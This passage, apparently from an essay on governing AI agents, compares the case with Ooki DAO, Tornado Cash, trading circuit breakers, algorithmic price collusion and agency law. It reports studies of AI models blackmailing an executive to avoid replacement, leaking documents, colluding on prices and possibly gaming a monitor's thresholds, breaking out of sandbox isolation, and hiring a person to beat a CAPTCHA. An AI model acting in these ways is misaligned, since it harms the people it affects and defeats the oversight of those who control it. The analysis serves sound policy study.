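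The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator, alleged that the founders made the change to put the business beyond the law. It sued Ooki DAO in September 2022 for offering illegal trades, operating without registration and failing to check its customers' identities.

A plaintiff must serve the defendant with formal notice of the lawsuit. Ooki DAO had no address or officers, so the CFTC sent the papers through the help chat box on the DAO's website and posted them in its online forum. Soon afterwards, someone posted in the forum acknowledging the lawsuit and discussing what to do next.

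Four outside groups, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, asked the court to reconsider its approval of this method. Some argued that the DAO was a technology, so suing it was like trying to hold the internet liable. Judge William Orrick of the US District Court for the Northern District of California rejected this argument in *Order Concluding That Service Has Been Achieved* (2022), writing that the trading service was unregistered and "someone must be responsible". He reasoned that the CFTC was suing a group of people, because the token holders controlled the software through its keys. They had joined by mutual consent for a common purpose, which made them an unincorporated association, a legal category for groups that have never registered as a company.

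At the hearing, Orrick learned from the CFTC that Bean and Kistner held tokens themselves and lived in the United States. In an *Order to Serve Individuals or Show Cause* (2022), he told the CFTC to serve both men as well, and it did. Although the founders had given up their offices, the court could still reach them as token holders.

Nobody defended Ooki DAO in the CFTC's case against it. Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case* quotes a lawyer, Jason Civalleri, who pointed out that anyone who appeared would identify themselves as a member and might become personally liable. Personal liability can give members a reason to obey the law, but it can also discourage them from coming forward once a case begins.

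Orrick gave judgment for the CFTC in June 2023. The *Order Granting Motion for Default Judgment* (2023) imposed a penalty of $643,542, three times the $214,514 the law allowed per violation. It also permanently barred the DAO from further violations and ordered its website removed. According to the CFTC (2023), the removal order also applied to any outside company that hosted the site or registered its domain name.

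The order targeted the website through which the public found and used the smart contracts, and left the contracts themselves on Ethereum. Orrick wrote that closing the site "may be the only way of ensuring the permanent injunction has any effect". A skilled user might still reach the code directly, but the trading service is a much smaller problem if most customers can't find it.

Collecting the penalty was also difficult, because token holders controlled the DAO's treasury. The CFTC had some leverage because, in an earlier administrative order, it had found the founders liable, as members, for debts arising from the DAO's violations.

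The case gives some support to the view that existing tools are enough, but it has two weaknesses as a precedent. Because the DAO did not respond, Orrick took the CFTC's well-pleaded allegations as true, and a defendant with good lawyers might have contested them. More importantly, people were running Ooki DAO all along. They voted to change its name and to compensate customers who had lost money in security breaches. The case shows that a court can find people who try to hide behind software, but it doesn't show what a court could do about an organisation that no people run.

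### Tornado Cash

Tornado Cash comes closer to software with nobody in charge. It is a mixer, a service that hides where cryptocurrency came from. Users pay into a common pool and later withdraw the same amount to a fresh address, so an observer can't easily match withdrawals to deposits. This can protect thieves as well as people who want to donate privately to a political cause. In 2020 the developers permanently gave up the power to change the smart contracts behind the main pools. Since then, nobody, including the developers, has been able to alter those contracts or switch them off.

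In August 2022 the United States Treasury put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list, saying North Korean state hackers had used it to launder stolen money. The listing made it illegal for Americans to use the service. Six users sued and lost in a Texas district court, but in November 2024 the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit ruled for them in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*.

The main statute behind the sanctions dates from 1977 and lets the government block "property" in which a foreign person or organisation has an interest. The judges reasoned that property must be something somebody can own, and that an owner can keep other people out. Nobody can keep anyone out of the unchangeable pools, so nobody owns them. The Treasury argued that its regulations count contracts and services as property, but the judges said that a contract needs at least two parties and these smart contracts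 have nobody on the other side. They also rejected the argument that the code was a service, because it worked as a tool, without human effort.

The ruling interprets only the word "property" in sanctions law and covers only code that nobody can change. The judges acknowledged the disadvantages of leaving uncontrollable technology outside the sanctions power, but held that it was up to Congress to fix this. A new statute could not stop the pools from working. It could forbid people to use them, and the threat of prosecution would deter many users, though probably not North Korean hackers.

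The Treasury took Tornado Cash off its sanctions list in March 2025. The following month, a federal district court in Texas held that the listing had been unlawful and barred the Treasury from enforcing it.

Prosecutors had more success against the developers. In May 2024 a Dutch court convicted one of them, Alexey Pertsev, of money laundering and sentenced him to five years and four months in prison, and he appealed. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted another, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. The jurors could not agree on charges of conspiring to launder money and conspiring to violate sanctions.

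Critics of these prosecutions say that publishing a privacy tool should not make a programmer responsible for every criminal who uses it, particularly when the programmer can no longer control the tool. Prosecutors argued that the developers ran and profited from a business around the code. The convictions may discourage others from releasing similar software. But because the developers gave up control in 2020, no court could later order them to shut the pools down.

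### From simple code to agents that plan

In both disputes, the authorities succeeded where they could reach a person, an asset or a website, and struggled with code that needed none of these. This makes Bayern's memberless company look less threatening than Tornado Cash, whose pools escaped sanctions partly because nobody owned them. A claimant can sue a company by name and serve papers on its registered agent, and a court can seize its property. LoPucki treats the legal entity as a shield for the algorithm. It can be one, especially if its ownership is secret, but it also gives courts something to act against.

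AI agents could be easier or harder to control than this simple code. They depend much more on outside suppliers. Ethereum's computers keep the Tornado Cash pools available along with everything else on the network, and users pay for each transaction. An AI agent needs someone to supply computing power for as long as it runs. If a cloud company supplies it, a court can order the company to stop, much as Orrick's order reached the companies hosting Ooki DAO's website. Such an order works less well if the agent's model is small enough to run on an ordinary computer, or if the agent can find a supplier in a country that ignores the order.

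Punishment might also work better on an AI agent than on a smart contract. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that AI agents need money and computing power to achieve almost any goal, so a competent agent will avoid conduct that would make it lose more of these than it gains. It wouldn't have to care about money for its own sake. A smart contract can't respond to a threat this way because it does the same thing whatever the consequences.

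The threat of punishment only works if the law punishes the right agent, but AI agents can copy themselves, split up and vanish. Arbel and colleagues imagine a householder who asks an AI agent to speed up the internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself and brings in other companies' agents to help. Three months later, the FBI asks the householder about unauthorized use of a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents involved no longer exist, and nobody can establish which one decided to use the network. The Tornado Cash pools, by contrast, stay at fixed addresses on a public record.

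The ability to plan matters most while a case is under way. The CFTC sued Ooki DAO in September 2022, established three months later that it had served the defendant, and won its judgment more than eight months after suing. The software did nothing to avoid enforcement during that time. An AI agent that learned of the lawsuit could move its money, open a second website and form a new company in another state before the first hearing. It could also pass its money through a mixer that nobody can switch off. Human fraudsters do similar things, but more slowly, because they usually need other people's help.

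## Trading and pricing programs under market regulation

The CFTC took more than eight months to win its judgment against Ooki DAO. A faulty trading program can lose hundreds of millions of dollars in under an hour, so regulators can't rely on lawsuits to contain one. Instead, they require brokers and exchanges to build automatic limits into the market. These limits are the best precedent for the view that existing regulators can control fast software that acts on its own. The precedent is weaker for programs that set the prices of ordinary goods, because those programs can harm customers without anyone breaking the law.

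### The flash crash and the limits on trading

In the flash crash of May 6, 2010, American share prices plunged and then regained most of the loss the same afternoon. Staff at the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the stock market, spent months reconstructing the trades for a joint report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). Bart Chilton (2010), a CFTC commissioner, wrote in *Crash Cart* that there was no single culprit. Bad economic news from Europe had made traders nervous, and by mid-afternoon sellers were struggling to find buyers. One firm then used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to a share index, worth more than $4 billion.

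According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program placed sell orders equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. If traders exchanged 10,000 contracts in one minute, it would try to sell 900 in the next. This makes sense in a calm market, where heavy trading usually means plenty of buyers. In a panic, traders may pass the same contracts back and forth, and the program then sells faster because volume has risen. Within minutes, the disruption had spread to other markets.

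An automatic safeguard at the futures exchange paused trading in the contracts for five seconds, and prices soon began to recover. Safeguards that halt trading when prices move too far are called circuit breakers. American exchanges had used market-wide circuit breakers since the crash of 1987, and after 2010 regulators tightened them and added limits for individual shares. For most of the trading day, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 now stops all share trading for 15 minutes, as does a 13% fall. A 20% fall ends trading for the day. Each large company's shares also have a price band that moves with recent prices, and trading in them pauses for five minutes if the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds.

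Circuit breakers act on the whole market or on one share, whoever is trading. The SEC's Market Access Rule, adopted in November 2010, applies to brokers whose computers connect directly to an exchange. A broker must have automatic checks that reject an order before it reaches the market if it would exceed a preset financial limit for the customer or the firm, if its price or size looks wrong, or if it seems to duplicate another order. The broker must also keep a written description of these checks and review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply with the rule.

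Together, these safeguards meet three of the conditions of control. The chief executive is accountable. The automatic checks work as fast as the trading program, and a halt gives people time to work out what has gone wrong. Both the broker and the exchange can stop the program, because it can't trade without them.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

The Market Access Rule was already in force when Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, lost control of its software on August 1, 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the case, traces the failure to code that the company had stopped using nine years earlier.

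Knight's order router split large "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders, which it sent to exchanges. Until 2003 it sometimes did this with a function called Power Peg, which counted the shares traded and stopped when the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg that year but left it on its servers. In 2005 its engineers moved the counter to another part of the software, and nobody tested whether Power Peg still worked without it.

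In July 2012, Knight's engineers prepared for a new trading program at the New York Stock Exchange by writing code to replace Power Peg. They reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician then failed to copy the new code to one of the router's eight servers. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the work, and nobody noticed the mistake.

When the market opened on August 1, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the reused setting started Power Peg. Its counter no longer worked, so it kept sending child orders after the parent orders were complete. In about 45 minutes, 212 parent orders produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owing about $3.15 billion of shares it had sold but didn't own. It lost more than $460 million.

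Knight had some warning. From 8:01 that morning, an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails containing the error message "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff didn't usually read them. An employee who saw the fault might have phoned someone, but an automatic report is useful only if someone is assigned to read it.

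Several simple checks would have limited the damage. Knight did not compare the orders leaving the router with those entering it. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not stop the router. Senior staff could see the positions growing on a monitoring screen, but the screen didn't show the limits or raise an alarm, and it became inaccurate when trading was heavy.

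Knight also had no procedure telling its engineers when to disconnect a faulty system, so they tried to repair the router while it was still trading, even though Knight could have stopped the program at any time. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which caused those servers to run Power Peg too.

Knight settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. It accepted a censure, paid a $12 million penalty and agreed to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under the Market Access Rule. The penalty was less than 3% of what Knight lost in trading, so the loss was a much heavier punishment. Less than a year after the loss, Knight's parent company combined with another trading firm. Brokers have a strong reason to prevent this kind of accident because they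 bear most of the loss, but a regulator couldn't count on that motive if a program mainly hurt people outside the firm.

The case provides mixed support for existing regulation. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the servers could have prevented the disaster, which would have required no new legal theory or scientific breakthrough. But the rule had not made Knight do that check. Knight's compliance department had reviewed the company's controls and found them adequate without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The chief executive had certified that Knight had "processes" for complying with the rule, not that its controls complied, and he had not noticed the error. Knight had also lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when a trading desk used test data by mistake, and had fixed only that problem.

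### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor cite the new circuit breakers that followed the flash crash as evidence that governments can regulate AI when it enters a field where mistakes have serious consequences. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, they expect AI to resemble electricity or the internet, which changed society over decades and remained under human control.

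Narayanan and Kapoor think people often picture control too narrowly, as either giving an AI system good values or having a person approve everything it does. Relying on the system's values leaves safety decisions to the AI, and a person who must approve everything tends to do so without real scrutiny. Engineers have many other methods, such as auditing a system before use, monitoring it, adding circuit breakers, and designing it to return to a safe state when it malfunctions. They can also give it access only to what it needs for the task, a principle called "least privilege". Where a job is too fast for people, as in parts of nuclear reactor control, engineers build narrow automatic tools and leave people in charge of the whole system.

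These methods are meant for misaligned systems as well as faulty ones. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an organisation would not trust an AI system with important decisions until it had proved reliable in less important ones. If someone told a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible and it stole them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. A deceptive system might behave well until it had enough power to do otherwise. They regard such deception as an engineering problem, because developers can inspect a system's internals and use other AI systems to help detect it. Financial controls and safety regulations would add further protection.

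Trading programs are only partial evidence for this view, because they don't look for ways round a limit. If Knight had connected the $2 million limit to its router, the router would have stopped there and not opened an account with another broker. It could also do harm only by trading, and the exchange or other trading venue could refuse any trade. An AI agent with internet access and a few passwords can do harm in many more ways. OpenAI reports in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that during security tests in July 2026 its models got round the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into another company's systems. The models were running with reduced safeguards, but the isolation that failed is a strict form of least privilege.

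The best defence of Narayanan and Kapoor's position is that engineers can put limits on an agent where it can't reach them. An exchange's circuit breaker runs on the exchange's computers, so it works whatever the trading program's goal. A bank could cap an AI agent's payments in the same way. This is a good reason to expect existing financial regulation to work fairly well for AI agents that trade or make payments. The argument is weaker for agents that write software or operate other companies' computers, because no single organisation is in a position to block the harm they could do.

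*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply posted on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. The flash crash gives this objection some force. Prices recovered within hours and regulators had years to improve the rules, so they could learn from the crash, but learning from accidents is a good method only if the early ones are small enough to recover from.

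Kapoor and Narayanan returned to the question in the institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI's unpredictable new abilities justify extraordinary government restrictions on what companies may release. They argue that restrictions would help for only a few months, because models that anyone can download are only months behind the best. They want governments to invest in resilience instead, for instance by helping hospitals, schools and power grids find their own security flaws. But they admit this requires competent, ordinary policymaking, which the United States is not very good at. Their case for existing tools is therefore stronger in principle than in practice, much as the Market Access Rule was at Knight.

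### High prices without an agreement

Cartel law generally applies only when competitors have agreed on something, which leaves a gap that matters for pricing programs. In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade, and managers who meet to fix prices can go to prison. European Union law forbids agreements and "concerted practices". But competitors can also keep prices high without communicating, because each expects the other to do the same. Economists call this tacit collusion, and it is usually legal.

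Suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road. Each earns $10,000 a week if both charge a high price, and $4,000 if both charge a competitive one. A station that undercuts its rival earns $18,000 that week, but the rival then cuts its price too, and both earn $4,000 a week from then on. Undercutting therefore gains $8,000 once and loses $6,000 in every later week. If a dollar earned a week later is worth a fraction *d* as much to the station, the later losses are worth $6,000 × *d*/(1 − *d*), which is more than $8,000 when *d* is above about 0.57. Two reasonably patient managers can therefore keep the price high without communicating, because each fears a price war.

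Software can end up in the same position. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes a 2020 study in which Calvano and colleagues showed that programs using Q-learning can learn to charge more than the competitive price in simulated markets. A Q-learning program estimates the profit that each price will bring, given recent prices. It usually charges the price with the highest estimate, occasionally tries another, and updates its estimates based on the results. The programs were not told to collude and could communicate only through their prices. When one cut its price, the other did too, and both then gradually returned to the higher level.

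This pattern looks like punishment for cheating, but research cited in *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) suggests that some apparent collusion comes from imperfect exploration. A program may stop experimenting before it discovers that a lower price would be more profitable. If so, better-designed programs would be more competitive, so the remedy might differ from the one for punishment, even though customers pay too much in both cases.

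Companies can now use a large language model to set prices, without a long period of trial and error in the market. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, found that agents built on such models quickly reached prices and profits above the competitive level on their own. Concern about price wars was one cause. Seemingly harmless changes to the wording of the instructions substantially affected prices. A company could therefore unknowingly raise its prices by rephrasing an instruction, and a regulator reading the instruction might see nothing wrong.

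Collusion between these agents is also fragile. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), patient language-model agents raised prices by 22% in groups of two and 36% in groups of three, but by only 11% in groups of four and 3% in groups of five. Collusion broke down entirely between a language-model agent and a Q-learning program, because the Q-learning program couldn't interpret the other's pricing patterns. The danger is probably greatest in markets where a few sellers use similar software. Many local markets have only a few sellers, and companies often buy software from the same suppliers.

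Existing law covers some price coordination through software. Companies that agree to fix prices remain liable if they use software to carry out the agreement. Regulators have also acted against competitors that share a pricing program. In 2024 the US Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents, alleging that landlords were giving it confidential data about their properties. RealPage agreed to settle the following year. A California law that took effect in January 2026 specifically addresses pricing algorithms used by more than one company.

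But neither the RealPage case nor the California law removes the need for an agreement or similar link between companies, so two sellers whose separate programs learn to keep prices high are probably acting legally. The Federal Trade Commission has a broader power over "unfair methods of competition", but in 1984 a federal appeals court overturned its attempt to use that power against pricing practices that companies had adopted independently. Criminal prosecutors would also have to prove intent.

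This gap is older than AI. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* points out that nobody can verify how executives arrive at tacit collusion either, so enforcement has to target what they do rather than what they think. Software may make the gap matter more, because it can watch rivals' prices constantly and respond at once. It also removes a common source of evidence. Competition authorities often break up cartels by offering leniency to the first member that confesses, but if two programs learned to collude without their owners' knowledge, nobody has anything to confess. Otherwise the conditions of control mostly hold, since the seller is easy to identify, minds losing money and can switch the program off, but no law requires it to do so.

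### Written bans and enforced fines

*Institutional AI* tested whether AI agents would stop colluding when told to, or only when penalized. The experiment used a Cournot market, in which firms choose how much to produce and their total output determines the price. It built on *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (Lin and colleagues, 2024), which found that language-model agents running two firms would divide a market between them.

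In Lin and colleagues' market, each firm could make two products. The first product cost one firm $40 a unit and the second cost it $50, while the other firm's costs were the reverse. The price of each product was $100 minus 50 cents for every unit of that product on sale. If each firm makes its most profitable response to the other's output, it produces about 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other, and both products sell for about $63. If the firms instead divide the market, with each making only its cheaper product, each produces 60 units, the price is $70, and each firm's profit rises from about $1,444 a round to $1,800.

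Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran a similar market with three newer models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. Both firms used the same model in some runs and different models in others. The agents could see recent prices, output and profits but couldn't talk to each other. The researchers did 90 runs under each of three regimes. In the first, the agents had no rule against collusion. In the second, their instructions banned it. In the third, a monitoring program looked for signs of collusion, such as each firm specializing in one product, and a second program imposed penalties. These began with a warning and rose to fines of 35%, 75% and 100% of a round's profit, then to temporary suspension from the market. Firms that returned to competition could earn relief from their fines.

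The researchers compared each run with independent competition and scored it from 0 to 4 on how much more specialized the firms were and how much more concentrated each product's market was.

| Regime | Average score | Strong or severe collusion | Severe collusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 3.10 | 71.1% | 50.0% |
| Written ban | 3.02 | 68.9% | 44.4% |
| Monitoring and penalties | 1.82 | 24.4% | 5.6% |

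The written ban made little difference, and one model, GPT-5 Mini, colluded more under the ban than without it. Penalties reduced collusion for every model and every pair of models. Pairs of different models colluded about as much as identical ones, so mixing suppliers may not reduce collusion unless the programs work in fundamentally different ways, as Q-learning programs and language models do.

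In theory, a firm that cares only about profit will compete if *pS* is at least as large as Δπ, where *p* is the chance of a penalty, *S* is its expected cost and Δπ is the extra profit from collusion. With the figures above, dividing the market perfectly earns each firm about $356 extra a round. A 35% fine on $1,800 is $630, which deters the firm if the chance of paying it is at least 56%. A 75% fine deters the firm if the chance is at least 26%. A written ban with no penalty sets *S* at zero, so even certain detection would not deter such a firm.

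These results support Arbel and colleagues' view, which Kolt doubts, that financial penalties can work on AI agents. But the penalized agents also received a notice every round about their status and how to recover, and the experiment did not separate the effects of the notices and the fines. Enforcement was also heavy, with 427 fines in 90 runs.

The scores measure how far the firms divided the market, not how much customers paid. Lin and colleagues' agents often settled at about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. By the formula above, the price would then be $57.50, lower than under independent competition. The monitoring program also looked for much the same signs that the researchers used to score the runs, so agents may have learned to avoid those signs without otherwise competing harder. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that fixed thresholds invite this kind of gaming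 and that a two-firm market leaves out much of what happens in a real one.

A competition authority could not simply copy the system, because it would be fining companies without proof of an agreement, and some of them would be innocent. Even when the firms in the experiment compete independently, each makes more of the product it can make cheaply. The researchers could calculate how much specialization to expect because they had set the firms' costs, whereas a regulator would have to get cost data from the companies it was investigating.

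## AI agents in the place of employees and representatives

A competition authority sees a pricing agent only from outside, but the company that uses the agent is more like an employer, because it chooses the agent, tells it what to do and can watch it work. Employers control their staff by selecting them carefully, rewarding good work with pay, checking what they do, and dismissing or suing those who misbehave. Employers have more reason to do this because the law makes them liable for many of the wrongs their staff commit at work. If the same methods work on AI agents, companies can control them mostly through good management.

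Kolt gives an example of how much these methods have to do. A user gives an agent $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on an online retail platform within a few months. The instruction leaves open which risks the agent may take, when it must ask permission, and whether it may hire help. A human manager would have to guess at some of this too, but would know that a bad guess could lead to dismissal or a lawsuit.

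### Checking and dismissing an AI agent

Kolt doubts that pay will help, since an agent may not want money and one built to want it might put its own profit first. The remaining tools are checking and dismissal. Kolt cites the law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, who say human checking is circular because companies buy AI systems to do better than people and then ask people to judge the results.

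Checking also takes a lot of labour. If an agent answers 10,000 customers a day and a person needs two minutes to check each answer, checking them all would take about 42 full-time workers. One person could check 240 answers a day and would soon find a common fault, but would take about six weeks on average to find a fault that appeared in only one answer a day. A second AI agent could check everything, which Kolt considers promising but risky. The monitor can fail in the same ways as the agent it watches, and people who trust it may stop checking for themselves.

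An employer who uses an AI agent may not know who is doing the work. The law that governs human representatives lets someone hired for a task pass it to a helper only with good reason to think the employer agrees, or in an emergency when the employer can't be reached. Some AI agents can start other agents whenever that seems useful, and can also recruit people. Kolt mentions a test in which researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4 to hire an online worker to solve a puzzle designed to keep bots out of websites. It is unclear whether such helpers should report to the agent that engaged them or to the person who started that agent.

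An agent seems easier to dismiss than an employee, because a company can switch it off without notice or severance pay. But the company may hesitate if much of its business depends on the agent, and a capable agent might resist. Engineers could try to make threats work on agents by building them to value their own freedom, as people do. Kolt warns that such agents would have a reason to prevent their shutdown.

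### Testing an agent before hiring it

Employers can also monitor and test an AI agent in ways they can't with a person. Kolt acknowledges that developers can make an agent record everything it does and can read the intermediate reasoning it writes while planning. They can also run experiments that would be impossible or unethical with staff. In one that Kolt cites, researchers trained models to deceive and found that standard safety training often failed to remove the deception.

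Because an AI agent can be copied, a company can test it far more thoroughly than it can vet a job candidate through interviews and references. It can put the agent through the same situation 100 times, with the agent remembering none of the earlier attempts, and count how often it misbehaves. If the agent never does, the company can be fairly confident that the true rate in that situation is below 3%, because an agent that misbehaved 3% of the time would have only about a 5% chance of passing all 100 runs. But an agent that handles 10,000 such situations a year could still misbehave in nearly 300 of them, so detecting rarer faults takes many more runs.

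The company also has to think of the right situations to test. Inspection can help with the ones it overlooks, but Kolt notes that an agent's written reasoning may not reflect how it reaches a decision, and that most successes in working out what happens inside models have involved very small ones. Few people outside the leading developers have the access needed for inspection. Inyoung Cheong and co-authors add in *Agents Aren't Agents* that language models choose their words partly at random and that providers keep updating them, so the same instruction may produce a different action tomorrow.

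### Blackmail at Summit Bridge

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic used this repeatability to study what AI agents do when their employer acts against their goals or plans to replace them. The researchers gave an AI model control of an email account at a fictional company, Summit Bridge, and instructed it to advance American industrial competitiveness. The emails revealed that the company was adopting a strategy that conflicted with this goal, and that an executive, Kyle Johnson, was having an affair and planned to replace the model that afternoon.

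The researchers tested 16 models from several developers. In the main comparison, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed Johnson in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. OpenAI's o3 often misunderstood the setting, so the researchers adapted the scenario for it. In that version, o3 blackmailed Johnson in 9% of runs.

When the researchers removed both the conflict over goals and the threat of replacement, no model blackmailed anyone. The threat alone led some models to blackmail. In a separate scenario, a conflict over goals alone led some to leak confidential documents to a rival company. Direct instructions not to endanger people or use personal information as leverage made blackmail less common but did not stop it. Similarly, a written ban on its own did little against collusion in the market experiment by Bracale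 Syrnikov and colleagues.

These results complicate Kolt's view that the trouble with AI agents is often a lack of competence. The models understood the situation well enough to find the one person they could pressure, and their written reasoning often acknowledged that blackmail was wrong. They had no salary or career to protect, but they acted as though they had something to lose. An agent may therefore resist dismissal even if its developers did not build it to value its freedom.

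Anthropic's researchers accepted much of the usual objection that the scenario was contrived. They had placed the affair next to the threat and closed off milder responses, so a model might have treated the emails as a story with an obvious next step. They knew of no case in which an agent had done this in real use. In another version, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. It blackmailed Johnson in 55% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of the runs where it concluded that it was in a test. This counts against the idea that the model blackmailed Johnson only because it recognized the scenario as fictional. It doesn't prove that believing the scenario made the model behave worse, because the researchers sorted the runs by the model's conclusion afterwards.

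There is also no human rate for comparison, because nobody has tested employees in the Johnson scenario. Some people do threaten their employers when they are about to lose their jobs, but employees would probably not resort to blackmail nearly every time, if only because it is a crime and the victim would know who had sent the email.

Anthropic has reported that its models from Claude Haiku 4.5 (October 2025) onwards never blackmail in this test. Francesca Gomez, an independent researcher, found that safeguards borrowed from the workplace, such as a channel for raising concerns, also greatly reduced blackmail in the older models. A developer can therefore correct a known fault in every copy of a model, which no employer can do with a workforce. But the improvement is harder to interpret than the original failure, because the scenario is now famous and newer models are better at recognizing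 tests. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of recognizing a test, the model misbehaved somewhat more often in some scenarios.

### What agency law expects

Agency law sets out what people and companies can expect from those who act for them, such as estate agents, lawyers and purchasing staff. American courts often rely on a summary of this law called the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*. The relationship begins when one person, the principal, and another, the agent, agree that the agent will act for the principal and under the principal's control.

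An agent must stay within the authority the principal has given, but few principals spell everything out. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) imagine a manager who hands an assistant a document that must reach an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The manager says it is urgent and picks up the phone before the assistant can ask anything. The assistant sends it by FedEx for $150, although UPS would have charged $100 and the post office $75. The assistant probably had implied authority to do this, because a reasonable person in the same position could have thought the manager would approve. If the manager had set a limit of $100, the assistant would have exceeded it and might have to repay $50.

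The agent also owes the principal loyalty. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of a principal who sends an agent to buy 100 widgets for $10,000. The agent finds them for $9,000, bills the principal for the full $10,000 and keeps the difference. The duty of loyalty forbids this even though the principal never did, so principals don't have to list every possible betrayal. Agents must also be as careful as competent people in their line of work would be.

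In return, principals must normally cover the costs and losses an agent incurs in doing authorized work. They are also responsible to outsiders for what the agent does within its authority, even if they regret giving the agent so much freedom. A company can be bound by a deal its agent had no permission to make, if the company led the other side to believe that the agent had permission. A principal is also liable for harm caused by its own carelessness in choosing, training or supervising the agent.

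Vicarious liability goes further because it does not require the employer to have done anything wrong. If a delivery driver carelessly hits a cyclist on the way to a customer, the employer must pay even if it hired carefully and trained the driver well. The main limit is that the employee must have been acting within the scope of the job. The employer would probably not have to pay if the driver had hit the cyclist while using the van for a weekend trip to the beach.

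None of this applies directly to an AI agent, because it cannot legally consent to the relationship and has no money to repay the $50. Lawyers who discuss AI and agency law mostly ask whether courts should treat the company behind the AI as they would treat an employer.

### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

According to *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a decision of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Jake Moffatt was booking a flight in November 2022 after their grandmother died. A chatbot on Air Canada's website suggested that Moffatt could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. Air Canada did not allow this and refused to refund the difference.

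Air Canada admitted that the chatbot's answer was misleading, but Out-Law News reports that the airline pointed out that the same message linked to the correct policy. The airline also argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives. McMillan's *A Word of Caution* reports that the airline claimed the chatbot was legally distinct from the company and responsible for its own mistakes.

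The tribunal disagreed. It found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving false information to someone who relies on it (Thompson 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*). The airline owed its customers a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The tribunal ordered it to pay $650.88 in damages. Moffatt did not have to check the chatbot's answer against the rest of the site, because customers can't be expected to compare one part of a company's website with another (Business Law Today).

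Air Canada's defence would have been weak even if a human had answered Moffatt. A call-centre employee is a separate legal person, but an airline still has to pay when that employee carelessly misinforms a customer, so the airline would have been liable even if the chatbot were treated as a member of staff. If the chatbot were instead treated as an independent person with no employer, Moffatt would have had a claim only against the chatbot, which had no assets.

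The decision carries limited weight as a precedent. The tribunal is not a court, and it hears only claims of up to $5,000, according to Lerners' *it was my chatbot not me*. The decision also rested on Air Canada's own carelessness, so it left open whether a company would be liable if it had tested its chatbot thoroughly and the chatbot had still misled someone. Vicarious liability would make a company pay for a careless employee's mistake even if the company had done nothing wrong, but a customer misled by a chatbot might have to prove that the company itself was at fault. Vicarious liability for AI agents would prevent companies from lowering their duty of care by replacing a person with an AI agent, which the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, whom Kolt cites, argue they should not be able to do.

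Kolt also relays the philosopher Matthew Oliver's warning against applying agency law to AI too literally. A principal is usually less liable for the wrongs of an agent who works independently than for those of one it controls closely. Applied to AI, this rule would reward companies for supervising their agents less.

### The case for adjusting existing law

*Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) argues that tort law, the law of civil wrongs, can handle most of these problems with targeted changes. For example, it may be hard to prove that an agent's unpredictable decision caused a loss. But courts already face this problem in medical cases, where a patient might not have recovered even with good treatment. Some courts compensate the patient for the lost chance of recovery. If a late diagnosis cut that chance from 40% to 15%, the patient might receive 25% of the full damages.

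Herbosch does see difficulties with very complex systems, and with systems whose benefits go largely to people other than those who would pay for the accidents. He also distinguishes a driver who chooses a self-driving car, and so has some control over the risk, from a hospital patient who has no control and doesn't know that AI is involved in the treatment. His analysis covers existing and foreseeable AI, which he describes as performing specific, targeted tasks. Some agents now do a much wider range of work, so his confidence may not extend to all of them.

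Desai and Riedl also expect existing methods to work, but they think Kolt examines the wrong ones. He considers controls designed for people and finds that they fit AI agents badly. Desai and Riedl instead treat agency law as a list of harms, and then ask how engineers could avoid each one in software. For example, if software stops an agent from exceeding its authority, the agent doesn't need to be deterred from doing so.

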